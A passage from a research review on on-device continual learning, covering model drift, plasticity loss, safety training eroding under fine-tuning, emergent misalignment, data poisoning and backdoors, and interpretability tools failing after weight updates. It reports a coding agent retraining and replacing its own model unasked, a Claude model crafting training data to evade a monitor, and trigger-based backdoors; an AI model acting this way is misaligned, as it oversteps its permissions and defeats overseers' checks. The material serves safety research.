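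Of the seven published training methods compared, only EATA stayed more accurate than the frozen model on every stream. EATA is ETA with an added penalty for moving away from the original weights. With a different network design, even EATA fell below the frozen model, scoring 38.5 against 42.0 on the medium stream. Press and colleagues proposed a baseline, RDumb, that runs ETA but restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images, so errors have little time to build up.

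Later methods do better and can avoid collapse, but not reliably. Lim and colleagues tested seven methods that were not in that comparison on the same kind of long stream, and four fell below the frozen model on at least one difficulty level. ROID, which keeps blending the original weights back in, did not fall below it on any level. Its average accuracy on the three levels was 49.9%, 40.5% and 12.5%, and rose to 51.4%, 42.8% and 22.2% when they added resets triggered by signs of collapse.

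The hard level deserves less attention than it gets, since nobody would deploy the frozen model at 1.3% accuracy either. But it does show that whether a method beats the frozen model can change from one experiment to another. EATA scored 8.7% there for Press and colleagues, well above the frozen model, but 0.8% in the rerun by Lim and colleagues, which is below it.

Repeated visits to the same conditions also gave mixed results. On four severe distortions, ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6% on the first visit to 35.8% on the twentieth, compared with 3.1% for the frozen model. On another set of images, with 109 classes, ETA's accuracy fell from 41.2% on the first visit to 34.2% on the twentieth, only slightly above the frozen model's 32.5%.

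### Why an averaged teacher only delays the errors

Many methods try to break the loop of self-reinforcing errors with two copies of the network. A "student" learns from the answers of a "teacher", and the teacher's weights are a slow average of the student's:

$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

With the usual $\beta = 0.999$, the original weights keep a direct share of $0.999^n$ in the teacher, which is about 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then the teacher consists almost entirely of past students, and it passes their mistakes on to the next student. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested the effect over 20 repeats of a standard sequence. In a stripped-down version of one method, the student averaged 27.3% accuracy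 on a single pass, compared with 18.0% for the frozen model, but only 7.9% over 20 passes. When they froze the teacher and let only the student learn, the student averaged 28.8% on a single pass and 31.3% over 20.

They then tested four complete methods on five long benchmarks with two batch sizes. The adapting model finished at least one point below the frozen one in 21 of the 40 cases, compared with three when the teacher stayed fixed. One method, CoTTA, scored 52.8% on one long benchmark when it learned from 64 images at a time, but 3.8% when it learned from 10. This drop is a problem for small devices, which may not have the memory for large batches.

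In the case where CoTTA reached 52.8% accuracy, fixing its teacher lowered that to 35.4%, still nearly twice the frozen model's score. A user with a short job and well-chosen settings would therefore prefer the version that drifts. But settings are hard to choose without correct answers to check against, and raising CoTTA's learning rate tenfold cut its accuracy from 52.8% to 4.1%.

Sójka and colleagues also counted negative flips, inputs that the original model got right and the adapted model got wrong. CoTTA's negative flips increased from one repeat to the next, even on benchmarks where its overall accuracy was far above the frozen model's. Average accuracy can therefore be high even as the model loses more of the behaviour that was originally tested.

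### When the frozen model is the one that fails

The long-stream tests favor the frozen model. Press and colleagues chose each mixture of distortions so that the frozen model's accuracy stayed roughly constant, which makes the effect of adaptation easier to see. Outside a benchmark, a frozen model's accuracy can fall steadily as conditions change.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, compared a controller that kept learning with frozen copies of it in a toy simulation. The controller learned to swing a hinged rod upright and hold it there. Every 30,000 steps they saved a frozen copy and ran it beside the original, which went on learning for 250,000 steps. When the hinge stayed the same, the frozen copies did as well as the learner once it had mastered the task. When the hinge gradually rusted, the frozen copies got worse because they had never learned to push hard enough, while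 the learner stayed close to its best. The result held across 30 runs.

The simulation favours learning about as much as the long streams favour freezing the model. Rust only builds up, so an old controller must eventually fail. The learner also receives an accurate score after every step, while Tent receives none. Whether a device has trustworthy feedback probably matters more than whether it learns. Behdin and colleagues limit their case for continual learning to systems with such feedback, and acknowledge that a degraded sensor could corrupt it.

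### Loss of plasticity

Even when its training labels are correct, a network that trains for long enough may gradually lose its plasticity, or ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed this by training image networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of object apart. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so falling scores meant that the networks were learning less well. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear model (one with no hidden layers) and sometimes did worse.

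The same happened with a simulated ant learning to walk. With the ground's friction held constant, it improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Most of the network's units had gone dormant. A learner can therefore lose what it has gained even when its environment doesn't change.

One remedy, a penalty on large weights, let the image networks keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks. Continual backpropagation, which repeatedly picks a few little-used units and gives them new random weights, worked best. It also complicates auditing, because two copies that learn from identical data will develop different weights unless they also draw the same random numbers.

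Larger models seem to hold out longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights (leaving out those that encode the vocabulary) on eight languages in rotation. After each full cycle they took a copy and measured how quickly it learned Vietnamese. All the models eventually got slower at this. The smallest worsened straight after the first cycle, and an 83-million-weight model only after the seventh. The onset roughly followed

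$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ counts blocks of 5 billion tokens (word fragments). Doubling the size delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. Extrapolated to a billion weights, the formula gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens. Models trained on a constant mixture of the languages also lost plasticity, and none of the internal changes that the researchers measured fully explained why.

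The effects were small, and the experiments used far more text than one person produces. A single cycle is 40 billion tokens, which would take a phone's owner about 11,000 years to type at 10,000 tokens a day. Loss of plasticity seems a more realistic worry for controllers and sensors that learn many times a second.

### How far identical copies diverge

Average accuracy doesn't show whether two devices still behave alike. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network, altered one copy very slightly, and then trained both on the same data in the same order. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the error rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. A high barrier means the networks have settled on different solutions. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to produce a high barrier. The same change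 made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect.

A shipped model is long past that stage, and pretrained networks were generally orders of magnitude more stable. But more pretraining didn't always help. On two language tasks, fully pretrained versions of the language model BERT diverged more than versions with a tenth or a hundredth as much pretraining. The gaps between copies also did not grow exponentially, which is mildly encouraging for forecasting how a learning system will change. However, these networks were learning one fixed task rather than learning from a changing stream of data.

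Copies in different homes also receive different data. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (2018) compares a model merged from many devices with one trained centrally from the same starting weights, using

$$\frac{\lVert w^{\text{merged}} - w^{\text{central}}\rVert}{\lVert w^{\text{central}}\rVert}$$

This distance grew as the data on each device narrowed from a mixture of all classes to two classes and then to one. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) looks at individual devices learning to recognise pictures of clothing. The devices all settled at about the same distance from the shared model when their data were similar, but when the data differed strongly, the distances increased and some devices stayed far from the rest. Federated devices regularly receive the merged model, which pulls them together, so devices that learn privately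 would presumably spread further apart.

Copies of a model that learn the same material in different orders can end up performing differently. *TRACE* (2026) reports teaching an 8-billion-weight language model mathematics, medicine and programming in all six possible orders, with a method meant to protect earlier skills. The final average score ranged from 53.0 to 62.3. A nine-point gap would be large for two owners who taught their copies the same three subjects, though the paper calls the result robust because every order beat the baseline. In *MedCL-Bench* (2026), which covers eight orders of biomedical tasks, plain training on one task after another was among the methods most sensitive to order. *Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (2026) describes a similarly strong dependence across 50 random orders in each domain.

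Two studies of test-time adaptation seem to contradict this. *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2022) reports errors between 10.0% and 10.4% across ten random orders of the same images. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average variation of less than 0.15 points over three orders. But shuffling individual images leaves roughly the same mixture at every moment, whereas changing the order of whole subjects changes what the model learned last. *Back to the Source* (2022) reports that Tent fails when images arrive grouped by class instead of shuffled. A camera in someone's kitchen records the same few things for hours, which is closer to the grouped case.

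Two models with equal accuracy can also disagree on many inputs. If each is wrong on 10% of inputs, they can disagree on up to 20%, because they may be wrong on different ones.

### From benchmark streams to years of use

The longest of these image streams has 7.5 million pictures, which a camera would take in about three days at 30 frames a second or about 14 years at one picture a minute. We therefore need to know how often a device updates itself to convert benchmark length into a service life. A stream long enough to reveal one method's failure may also be too short to reveal another's. When Sójka and colleagues gave CoTTA a teacher that changed ten times more slowly than usual, it beat the fixed teacher over 20 repeats but fell well behind over 100.

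The changes in these streams are also artificial. Press and colleagues distort a standard set of photographs with computer-generated blur, noise and weather effects, and other researchers replay the same sequence repeatedly. Real conditions may change more slowly, which would make the benchmarks too harsh, or they may bring objects and faults that no benchmark contains. In their survey of learning on microcontrollers, Pavan and colleagues found a persistent gap between benchmarks and real deployments.

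A recorded stream, such as an image benchmark, also stays the same whatever the model answers. Behdin and colleagues give the contrasting example of a recommendation system that keeps suggesting the same kind of content until its user's tastes change, which changes the data the system learns from next.

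## Experiments on whether safety training survives later updates

Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. It changes the same weights that hold the model's other abilities, so later updates can undo it. The loss is easy to miss because a model can stop refusing dangerous requests while its accuracy stays the same, and most owners never ask for anything dangerous.

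The researchers ran all the experiments in this section on servers, not on phones, microcontrollers or neuromorphic chips. Nearly all of their models were language models with billions of weights, and the smallest are about the size that a recent phone can run. The results are much less relevant to a wake-word detector or a pressure sensor, because neither has trained refusals that an update could remove.

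### Refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary public datasets, gave them 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm. One pass through Alpaca, the set of general instructions that Bakman and colleagues also used, raised the share of Llama-2-7b-Chat's answers that received the worst rating from 0.3% to 16.1%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, another set of general instructions, had a slightly smaller effect. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally increased the harm.

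Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on eight newer models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. Each model had 15 training runs, and each run made 200 updates from 1,600 examples in one of five harmless datasets. They measured harmful compliance, the percentage of 288 harmful requests that a model answers as asked, and counted refusals as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points.

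| Model | Compliance before (%) | After, runs with weakened refusals (%) | After, other runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 34.0–59.0 (9 runs) | 0.3–1.4 (6 runs) |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 23.3–33.7 (9 runs) | 1.4–3.8 (6 runs) |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3 | 46.2–91.7 (9 runs) | 21.9–28.1 (6 runs) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3 | 18.1–23.6 (4 runs) | 1.7–15.3 (11 runs) |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0 | 11.8–47.6 (10 runs) | 0.3–8.3 (5 runs) |
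| Qwen3-14B | 1.4 | 13.2–35.8 (7 runs) | 0.7–11.1 (8 runs) |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1 | 13.2–21.9 (9 runs) | 0.3–1.0 (6 runs) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7 | 11.1–21.9 (9 runs) | 0.3–2.8 (6 runs) |

How much refusals weakened depended mostly on the kind of data. In the first seven models, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions left refusals almost unchanged, except that mathematics raised OLMo-2-13B's compliance by 23 to 35 points.

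A manufacturer still can't assume that training on mathematics is safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same mathematics dataset substantially weakened safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the runs by Cao and colleagues, however, Llama-3.1-8B still refused harmful requests after mathematics training. Both studies used the same general training method, so the disagreement may come from differences in training settings or scoring.

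Chance also affects how much safety training survives an update. When Cao and colleagues repeated a run with the same model and dataset but a different random seed, harmful compliance typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. Two owners could therefore teach their devices similar material and find that one device refuses harmful requests far less often than the other.

### What a personal adapter would change

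All the runs in the table used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which is a practical way to personalise a model on a phone. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product it adds:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With the width of 16 that Cao and colleagues chose, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000, or less than 1% as many. An owner's adapter therefore fits in a small file, and the original weights still match their signature. But the model computes with $W'$, and the table shows how much this small addition can weaken refusals. Training every weight weakened them more, taking Llama-3.1-8B to between 53.5% and 84.4% on the three instruction datasets, though the learning rate also differed.

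An owner who gave a device ten examples a day would take 160 days to supply 1,600, but the damage starts well before that. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, Cao and colleagues typically found a rise of 9 points, out of an eventual 22, after the first 25 updates. Those updates used 200 examples, or 20 days' worth. The conversion to days assumes that the owner's examples resemble a public dataset with a well-written answer to every question. Real corrections are shorter, messier and more repetitive, and could do more damage or less.

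### Honesty and forgotten information

The experiments by Bakman and colleagues suggest that a single harmless update is usually too small to matter, unless somebody has prepared the model to fail. Besides refusals, they measured honesty by the share of trivia questions a model answered correctly, and privacy by how much it revealed about fictitious authors it was supposed to have forgotten. The table shows the scores before and after one training step on 32 Alpaca examples.

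| Model | Trivia score before | Trivia score after | Forgotten facts before | Forgotten facts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 0.588 | 0.582 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fragile | 0.549 | 0.062 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 0.635 | 0.672 | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| Mistral-7B, fragile | 0.614 | 0.126 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

The ordinary models barely changed. In the fragile ones, the supposedly forgotten facts came back completely, so they had been stored in the models all along. Bakman and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models that hadn't been prepared this way also recovered deleted information after training on related material. A privacy test that finds nothing before an update therefore doesn't prove that the information is gone.

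Trivia questions are a rough measure of honesty, since a wrong answer can come from ignorance as well as deception. The cause is clearer than usual here because the fragile models had been trained to give deliberately false answers after an update.

### Why training one ability changes another

Suppose a toy chatbot computes a harm signal $h$ for each request. The signal is 1.0 for a question about robbing a bank and 0.2 for one about baking bread, because no request looks perfectly harmless. The chatbot multiplies $h$ by a weight $v$ and refuses if the result is above 0.5. With $v = 1$, it refuses the question about robbery and answers the one about bread.

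Now it trains only on harmless requests like the one about bread, each with a helpful answer, so the target for $vh$ is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update changes $v$ by

$$\Delta v = 0.1 \times (0 - 0.2v) \times 0.2 = -0.004v$$

After 200 updates, $v$ has fallen to about 0.45, while the harm signal hasn't changed. The robbery question now scores 0.45, so the chatbot answers it. The bread question's score has only fallen from 0.20 to 0.09, and the chatbot's owner sees no difference.

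Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to 138 updated versions. At the end of the request, the probes classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last point before the answer began, they classified a median of 39% of harmful requests as harmless in the models with weakened refusals. As in the toy chatbot, the activity for harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while the activity for harmless requests had stayed in place.

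So these models still carried information about which requests were harmful, but it had less effect on their answers. Cao and colleagues add that a probe detects what a model's activity contains, which may differ from what the model uses. An auditor who checked only whether an updated model could still recognise harmful requests would have passed all 138.

In the toy chatbot, an example with $h = 0$ does not change $v$. Arithmetic examples may do less damage for a similar reason, because they are never near the boundary between answering and refusing, though this is a guess. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies data on that boundary. It pairs harmless requests that a model at first refuses with harmless answers, then examines when the model's new willingness to answer extends to harmful requests. An owner who corrects an over-cautious assistant supplies this kind of data with good intentions.

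### Emergent misalignment

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow task begins to give harmful answers to ordinary questions, whereas weakened refusals matter only when somebody makes a harmful request. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model's answers to unrelated questions included recommendations of violence as a quick way to get money and arguments for wiping out humanity. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. The code's apparent purpose seems to have mattered more than its flaws.

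Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, with tasks that reward cheating, and even with facts or aesthetic preferences that look innocent one at a time. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested how general it is by training eight open models on each of 13 datasets, with one pass through the data each time. Their 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They leave out any item on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained to give bad medical advice would naturally give more of it. For each behaviour they compare the rate before training, $r$, with the rate after, $r'$:

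$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A model that deceives in 50% of cases before training and 75% afterwards has a shift of 0.5, because its deception rate rose by 25 percentage points out of a possible 50.

The average shift across behaviours and datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B. Four others fell between 0.197 and 0.236, while Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers hardly changed, so the shifts came from the bad answers rather than from training itself.

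The effect is therefore real and fairly common, but very uneven. Training on insecure code, the original recipe, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the eight questions that most studies have copied from Betley and colleagues, although discrimination still shifted by 0.18 on the larger test. Larger models were not reliably safer. The two newest models were affected least, but Domingues and colleagues suggest that the training may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because their adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

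Some of the other scores may also be unreliable. Ministral-3-14B lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so part of its shift may come from that loss. Each combination of model and dataset was run only once, which is weak evidence if random seeds affect these scores as much as they affected refusals.

Two papers examine why training on one narrow subject can cause misbehaviour on others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave on one subject alone, but only with an added penalty that discourages wider change. Without the penalty, general misbehaviour fits the training data better and withstands small disturbances to the model better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) links this general misbehaviour to something like a character that the training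 strengthens, and reports that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can also produce it in reasoning models. A small amount of further training on harmless data can reverse the effect, so a device that keeps learning might drift into general misbehaviour and out of it again between two audits.

### Language models that update before each answer

In test-time training, the language-model counterpart of test-time adaptation, a model makes a few updates on the request it has just received, answers, and then discards the updates. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) tested this on 50 harmful requests in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*. They generated ten answers to each request and counted it as a failure if any of the ten complied. The table gives the highest failure rate (in per cent) that each model reached with 1, 2, 5 or 10 updates. The last column gives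 the rate when an attacker supplied five harmful examples for the model to train on.

| Model | No updates | Trained on the request alone | Trained on an attacker's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 18 | 98 |
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 18 | 96 |
| Llama3 8B | 2 | 24 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 100 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 2 | 78 |
| Llama3 70B | 4 | 8 | 94 |

Training only on the request weakened the smaller models but had little effect on the two largest. Llama3 70B rose from 4 to 8, but each request is worth 2 points, so the difference is only two requests. More updates didn't always do more harm. Qwen3 8B rose from 0 to 16 after one update but was back at 2 after five.

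Antonelli and colleagues also found that heavy training on a single request can make a model produce nonsense, which automatic judges sometimes mistake for a harmful answer. The table corrects for these mistakes, which would otherwise have inflated the failure rate by up to 13 points.

These failures can't build up because the model returns to its original weights after each answer. A device that kept the updates would lose that protection.

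### Agents that learn from their own work

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using a web browser. Some agents write their own practice tasks and train on the results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) ran one such method for 200 steps on two versions of a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and tested safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually throughout the run. These were early versions of the model that had not yet had the usual training as chatbots, so the decline isn't strictly a loss of safety training. But a 70-billion-weight Llama model that had been through this training also became less safe after practising on tasks it had generated itself. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer, no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing websites.

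Freezing the weights would not have prevented all of these safety losses. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues kept a coding model's 480 billion weights fixed but let it collect written notes on what had worked in earlier programming tasks. After three rounds, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. This drop is as large as those caused by many weight updates, but people can read and delete the notes.

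*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes this kind of self-improvement as a loop in which the agent proposes changes to itself, the changes are ranked by score, and the highest-scoring one becomes permanent. A change can score highly without anyone having checked whether it is safe to reuse elsewhere. The survey found little evidence on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again.

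In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular released *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. In an experiment in the paper, a coding agent retrained and replaced the model that ran both the agent and the application it was maintaining, although nobody had asked it to do either.

### Deliberate interference with the training data

Someone may be able to change how a learning device behaves without access to its weights, by influencing what it learns from. For example, they could send it messages or place material where the device will read it. Researchers call this data poisoning.

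Training on as few as ten examples can undo much of a model's safety training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on ten harmful examples in five updates, and the share of its answers with the worst harm rating rose from 0.3% to 50.0%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples that contained nothing harmful and only taught it to put obedience first. The share rose from 0% to 87.3%, and none of the screening tools they tried flagged these examples.

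A later audit can also miss poisoning. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a backdoor by training it on a mix of harmful examples that contained a trigger and examples of proper refusals. On their normal safety test, the model gave the worst-rated answers to 4.2% of instructions, close to the 1.8% for the original model. The rate rose to 63.3% when they added the trigger to the instructions.

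Checking each batch of data by training a copy of the model on it and testing the copy can miss a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports poisoned data that does almost nothing by itself but creates a backdoor once a model also trains on clean data of the same kind. The first three rows below are for the language model Qwen3-8B and the last is for a small network that reads handwritten digits. All the rates are for inputs that contain the trigger.

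| Poisoned data | Effect measured | Poisoned data alone | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | Adopts a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Examples of cheating on tasks | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Mislabelled digits | Reads other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the first experiment, a copy of the model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. The lists contained no German, and a model trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the model answered in German in most conversations that mentioned the name and never in the others. Training for longer on only the original 5,000 lists did not produce this effect.

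Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation that can be illustrated with simple arithmetic. Suppose a model's tendency to speak German is the sum of a weight for "this is a number task" and a weight for "this is the trigger name". In the poisoned data the two always occur together, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits. Training happens to favour the task, giving it a weight of perhaps 0.9 and the name 0.1. In an ordinary conversation that mentions the name, only the 0.1 applies, so the model doesn't switch to German. The clean lists are number tasks without German, so training on them pushes the task weight towards 0. The name weight must then rise towards 1 to fit the poisoned lists, and the name alone becomes enough to make the model speak German.

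A learning device collects clean data every day, so it could complete such an attack without further help from the attacker. But the effect required a minimum number of poisoned examples. It was strongest when the clean data closely matched the poisoned data in task and format, and unrelated instructions didn't produce it. The rise in misaligned answers was also much smaller than the changes in language and persona.

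Screening each example for suspicious content has a different weakness, which is that an attacker can learn to disguise the data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers asked a Claude model for examples that would teach a small research model to misbehave and still get past a monitor similar to the company's own. Claude could test its examples against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers describe the contest as deliberately one-sided, and such a monitor is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. An attacker who couldn't test data against the monitor would have a harder job.

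A manufacturer that screens training data on its own servers can at least keep the monitor away from attackers. On-device learning removes this advantage if the owner's data never leaves the device, because the monitor then has to run there too. An attacker can buy the same device and practise evading the monitor.

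## Experiments on whether explanations of a model survive changes to its weights

Behavioural tests and screening of the training data can both miss a harmful update. An auditor who can see inside the model could instead try to use existing explanations of the model to check its workings. But researchers derive each explanation from one set of weights, and any later update can make it wrong.

### What three interpretability tools fix in place

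When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Probes, like those Cao and colleagues used, use these numbers to detect a concept. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, which are (1, 0) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones. A probe that reads the first number and raises an alarm above 0.5 makes no mistakes. After training, the probe's layer, direction and threshold stay fixed, even if the model changes. If an update rotates the model's direction for harm by 30 degrees, harmful requests give (0.87, 0.50), and the probe still detects them. After a rotation of 70 degrees, they give (0.34, 0.94), and the probe misses them all, although the model separates the two kinds of request as clearly as before.

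A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features and represents a layer's activations as a sum of a few of them. Researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Suppose (1, 0) is the feature for "harm" and (0, 1) the feature for "medicine". After the 30-degree rotation, the activations for a question about robbing a bank are represented as 0.87 harm plus 0.50 medicine. This sum matches the activations exactly, but it wrongly describes the question as partly about medicine.

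A circuit is a set of connected parts in a model that performs a task. Researchers find these parts by switching them off, or replacing their activity, and checking whether the model still succeeds. For example, a model reads that the key is in the red box and the coin is in the blue box, and has to say what the blue box contains. One part might find the words "blue box" and another might copy the object mentioned with them. If an update moves the copying to a different part, the circuit found before the update will include a part that no longer matters for the task.

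### Probes on retrained models

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones in four base models (language models before any chat training). Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by training the base model on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one (0.5 is guessing), and how far the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated.

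| Base model | AUC on base | AUC on reasoning model | Rotation | AUC on chat model | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

These successors had far more extra training than one owner could supply, yet the probes' AUC barely fell. The size of the rotation didn't predict the change in AUC. Under simple assumptions, a probe should keep a share of the separation equal to the cosine of the rotation angle, or 82% to 86% for the reasoning models. The probes kept 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect their output.

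The alarm threshold is a bigger problem. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models. The AUC depends only on how the prompts rank, so it doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount.

Other training did more damage. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned chat models on invented documents to give them particular beliefs and habits, then used probes from the original models to separate statements about real things from statements about fictional ones. The probes' AUC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B, but from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B. Training the same kind of update on Qwen's base model and adding it to the chat model's weights limited the fall to 0.75.

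However, Qwen's beliefs had changed too. It now gave the fictional Tyrell Corporation a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. A probe that read these new beliefs perfectly would also score worse against the facts. An auditor with only the old probe couldn't tell whether it was misreading the model's beliefs or the beliefs had become less accurate.

An auditor can also adjust a probe to a changed model without new labels. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between pairs of six models by running 600 ordinary sentences through both models and finding the rotation that best lined up their activations. On three tasks that concerned only the prompt, the moved probes kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of probes trained on the new model. They did worse at predicting behaviour. When predicting whether a model would change its answer to agree with the user,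 moved probes had an AUC of 0.62, compared with 0.82 for probes trained on the model itself. This was partly because the models changed their answers on different questions. Two copies of one device's model should differ less than models from different companies, but an auditor mostly wants to know about behaviour, where the moved probes did worst.

### Dictionaries that still fit but mislead

Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how well it reconstructs activations, and by this measure dictionaries often survive changes to a model's weights. Tsatsos cites 2024 work by Kissane and colleagues, who replaced activations in a chat version of Mistral-7B with a dictionary's reconstruction. A dictionary trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance at predicting the next word, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. But on an early Gemma model, the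 dictionary trained on the base model reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

Deleting weights gives similarly uneven results. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that a published dictionary for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variation in activations unexplained. After researchers deleted half the model's weights, this rose to 2.4% with one method of choosing which weights to delete and 7.7% with another. So the number of changed weights is a poor guide to whether a dictionary is still usable.

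A dictionary can also still fit well after training has changed what its entries do. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested base-model dictionaries on six chat models and found that they fitted only 7% to 8% worse. For Gemma-2-2B, they then ranked the entries by how much more strongly they responded to harmful instructions than to harmless ones. Only 5 entries were in the top 64 for both the base model and the chat model. When the researchers used the chat model's 64 entries to find and remove the direction behind refusals, the share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10%. Using the base model's 64 entries reduced it only to about 70%. A list of important entries made before the training would therefore have been mostly wrong afterwards.

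*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tracked dictionaries through five rounds in which a language model trained only on text it had written in the previous round. A control model trained on the same amount of real text. For the small model Pythia-160M, the original dictionary fitted the self-trained model worse after each round than it fitted the control. In Gemma-2-2B, an early layer barely changed, while a late layer changed a lot.

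Retraining the dictionary on the new activations restored most of the fit. But in Pythia, the few best entries for a concept still carried less information about it than in the control, although all the entries together carried as much as before. Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified dictionary, whose entries are the columns of a matrix $W$. Rotating the entries by a matrix $Q$ gives $W' = WQ$, and the reconstruction depends only on

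$$W'W'^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top$$

The fit is identical, but each entry now stands for something different. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind, and the researchers trained each sequence of models only once. Training a model only on its own text is also harsher than the training most devices would do, although a device that learns from its own guesses comes fairly close.

### Circuits that persist, and what training adds to them

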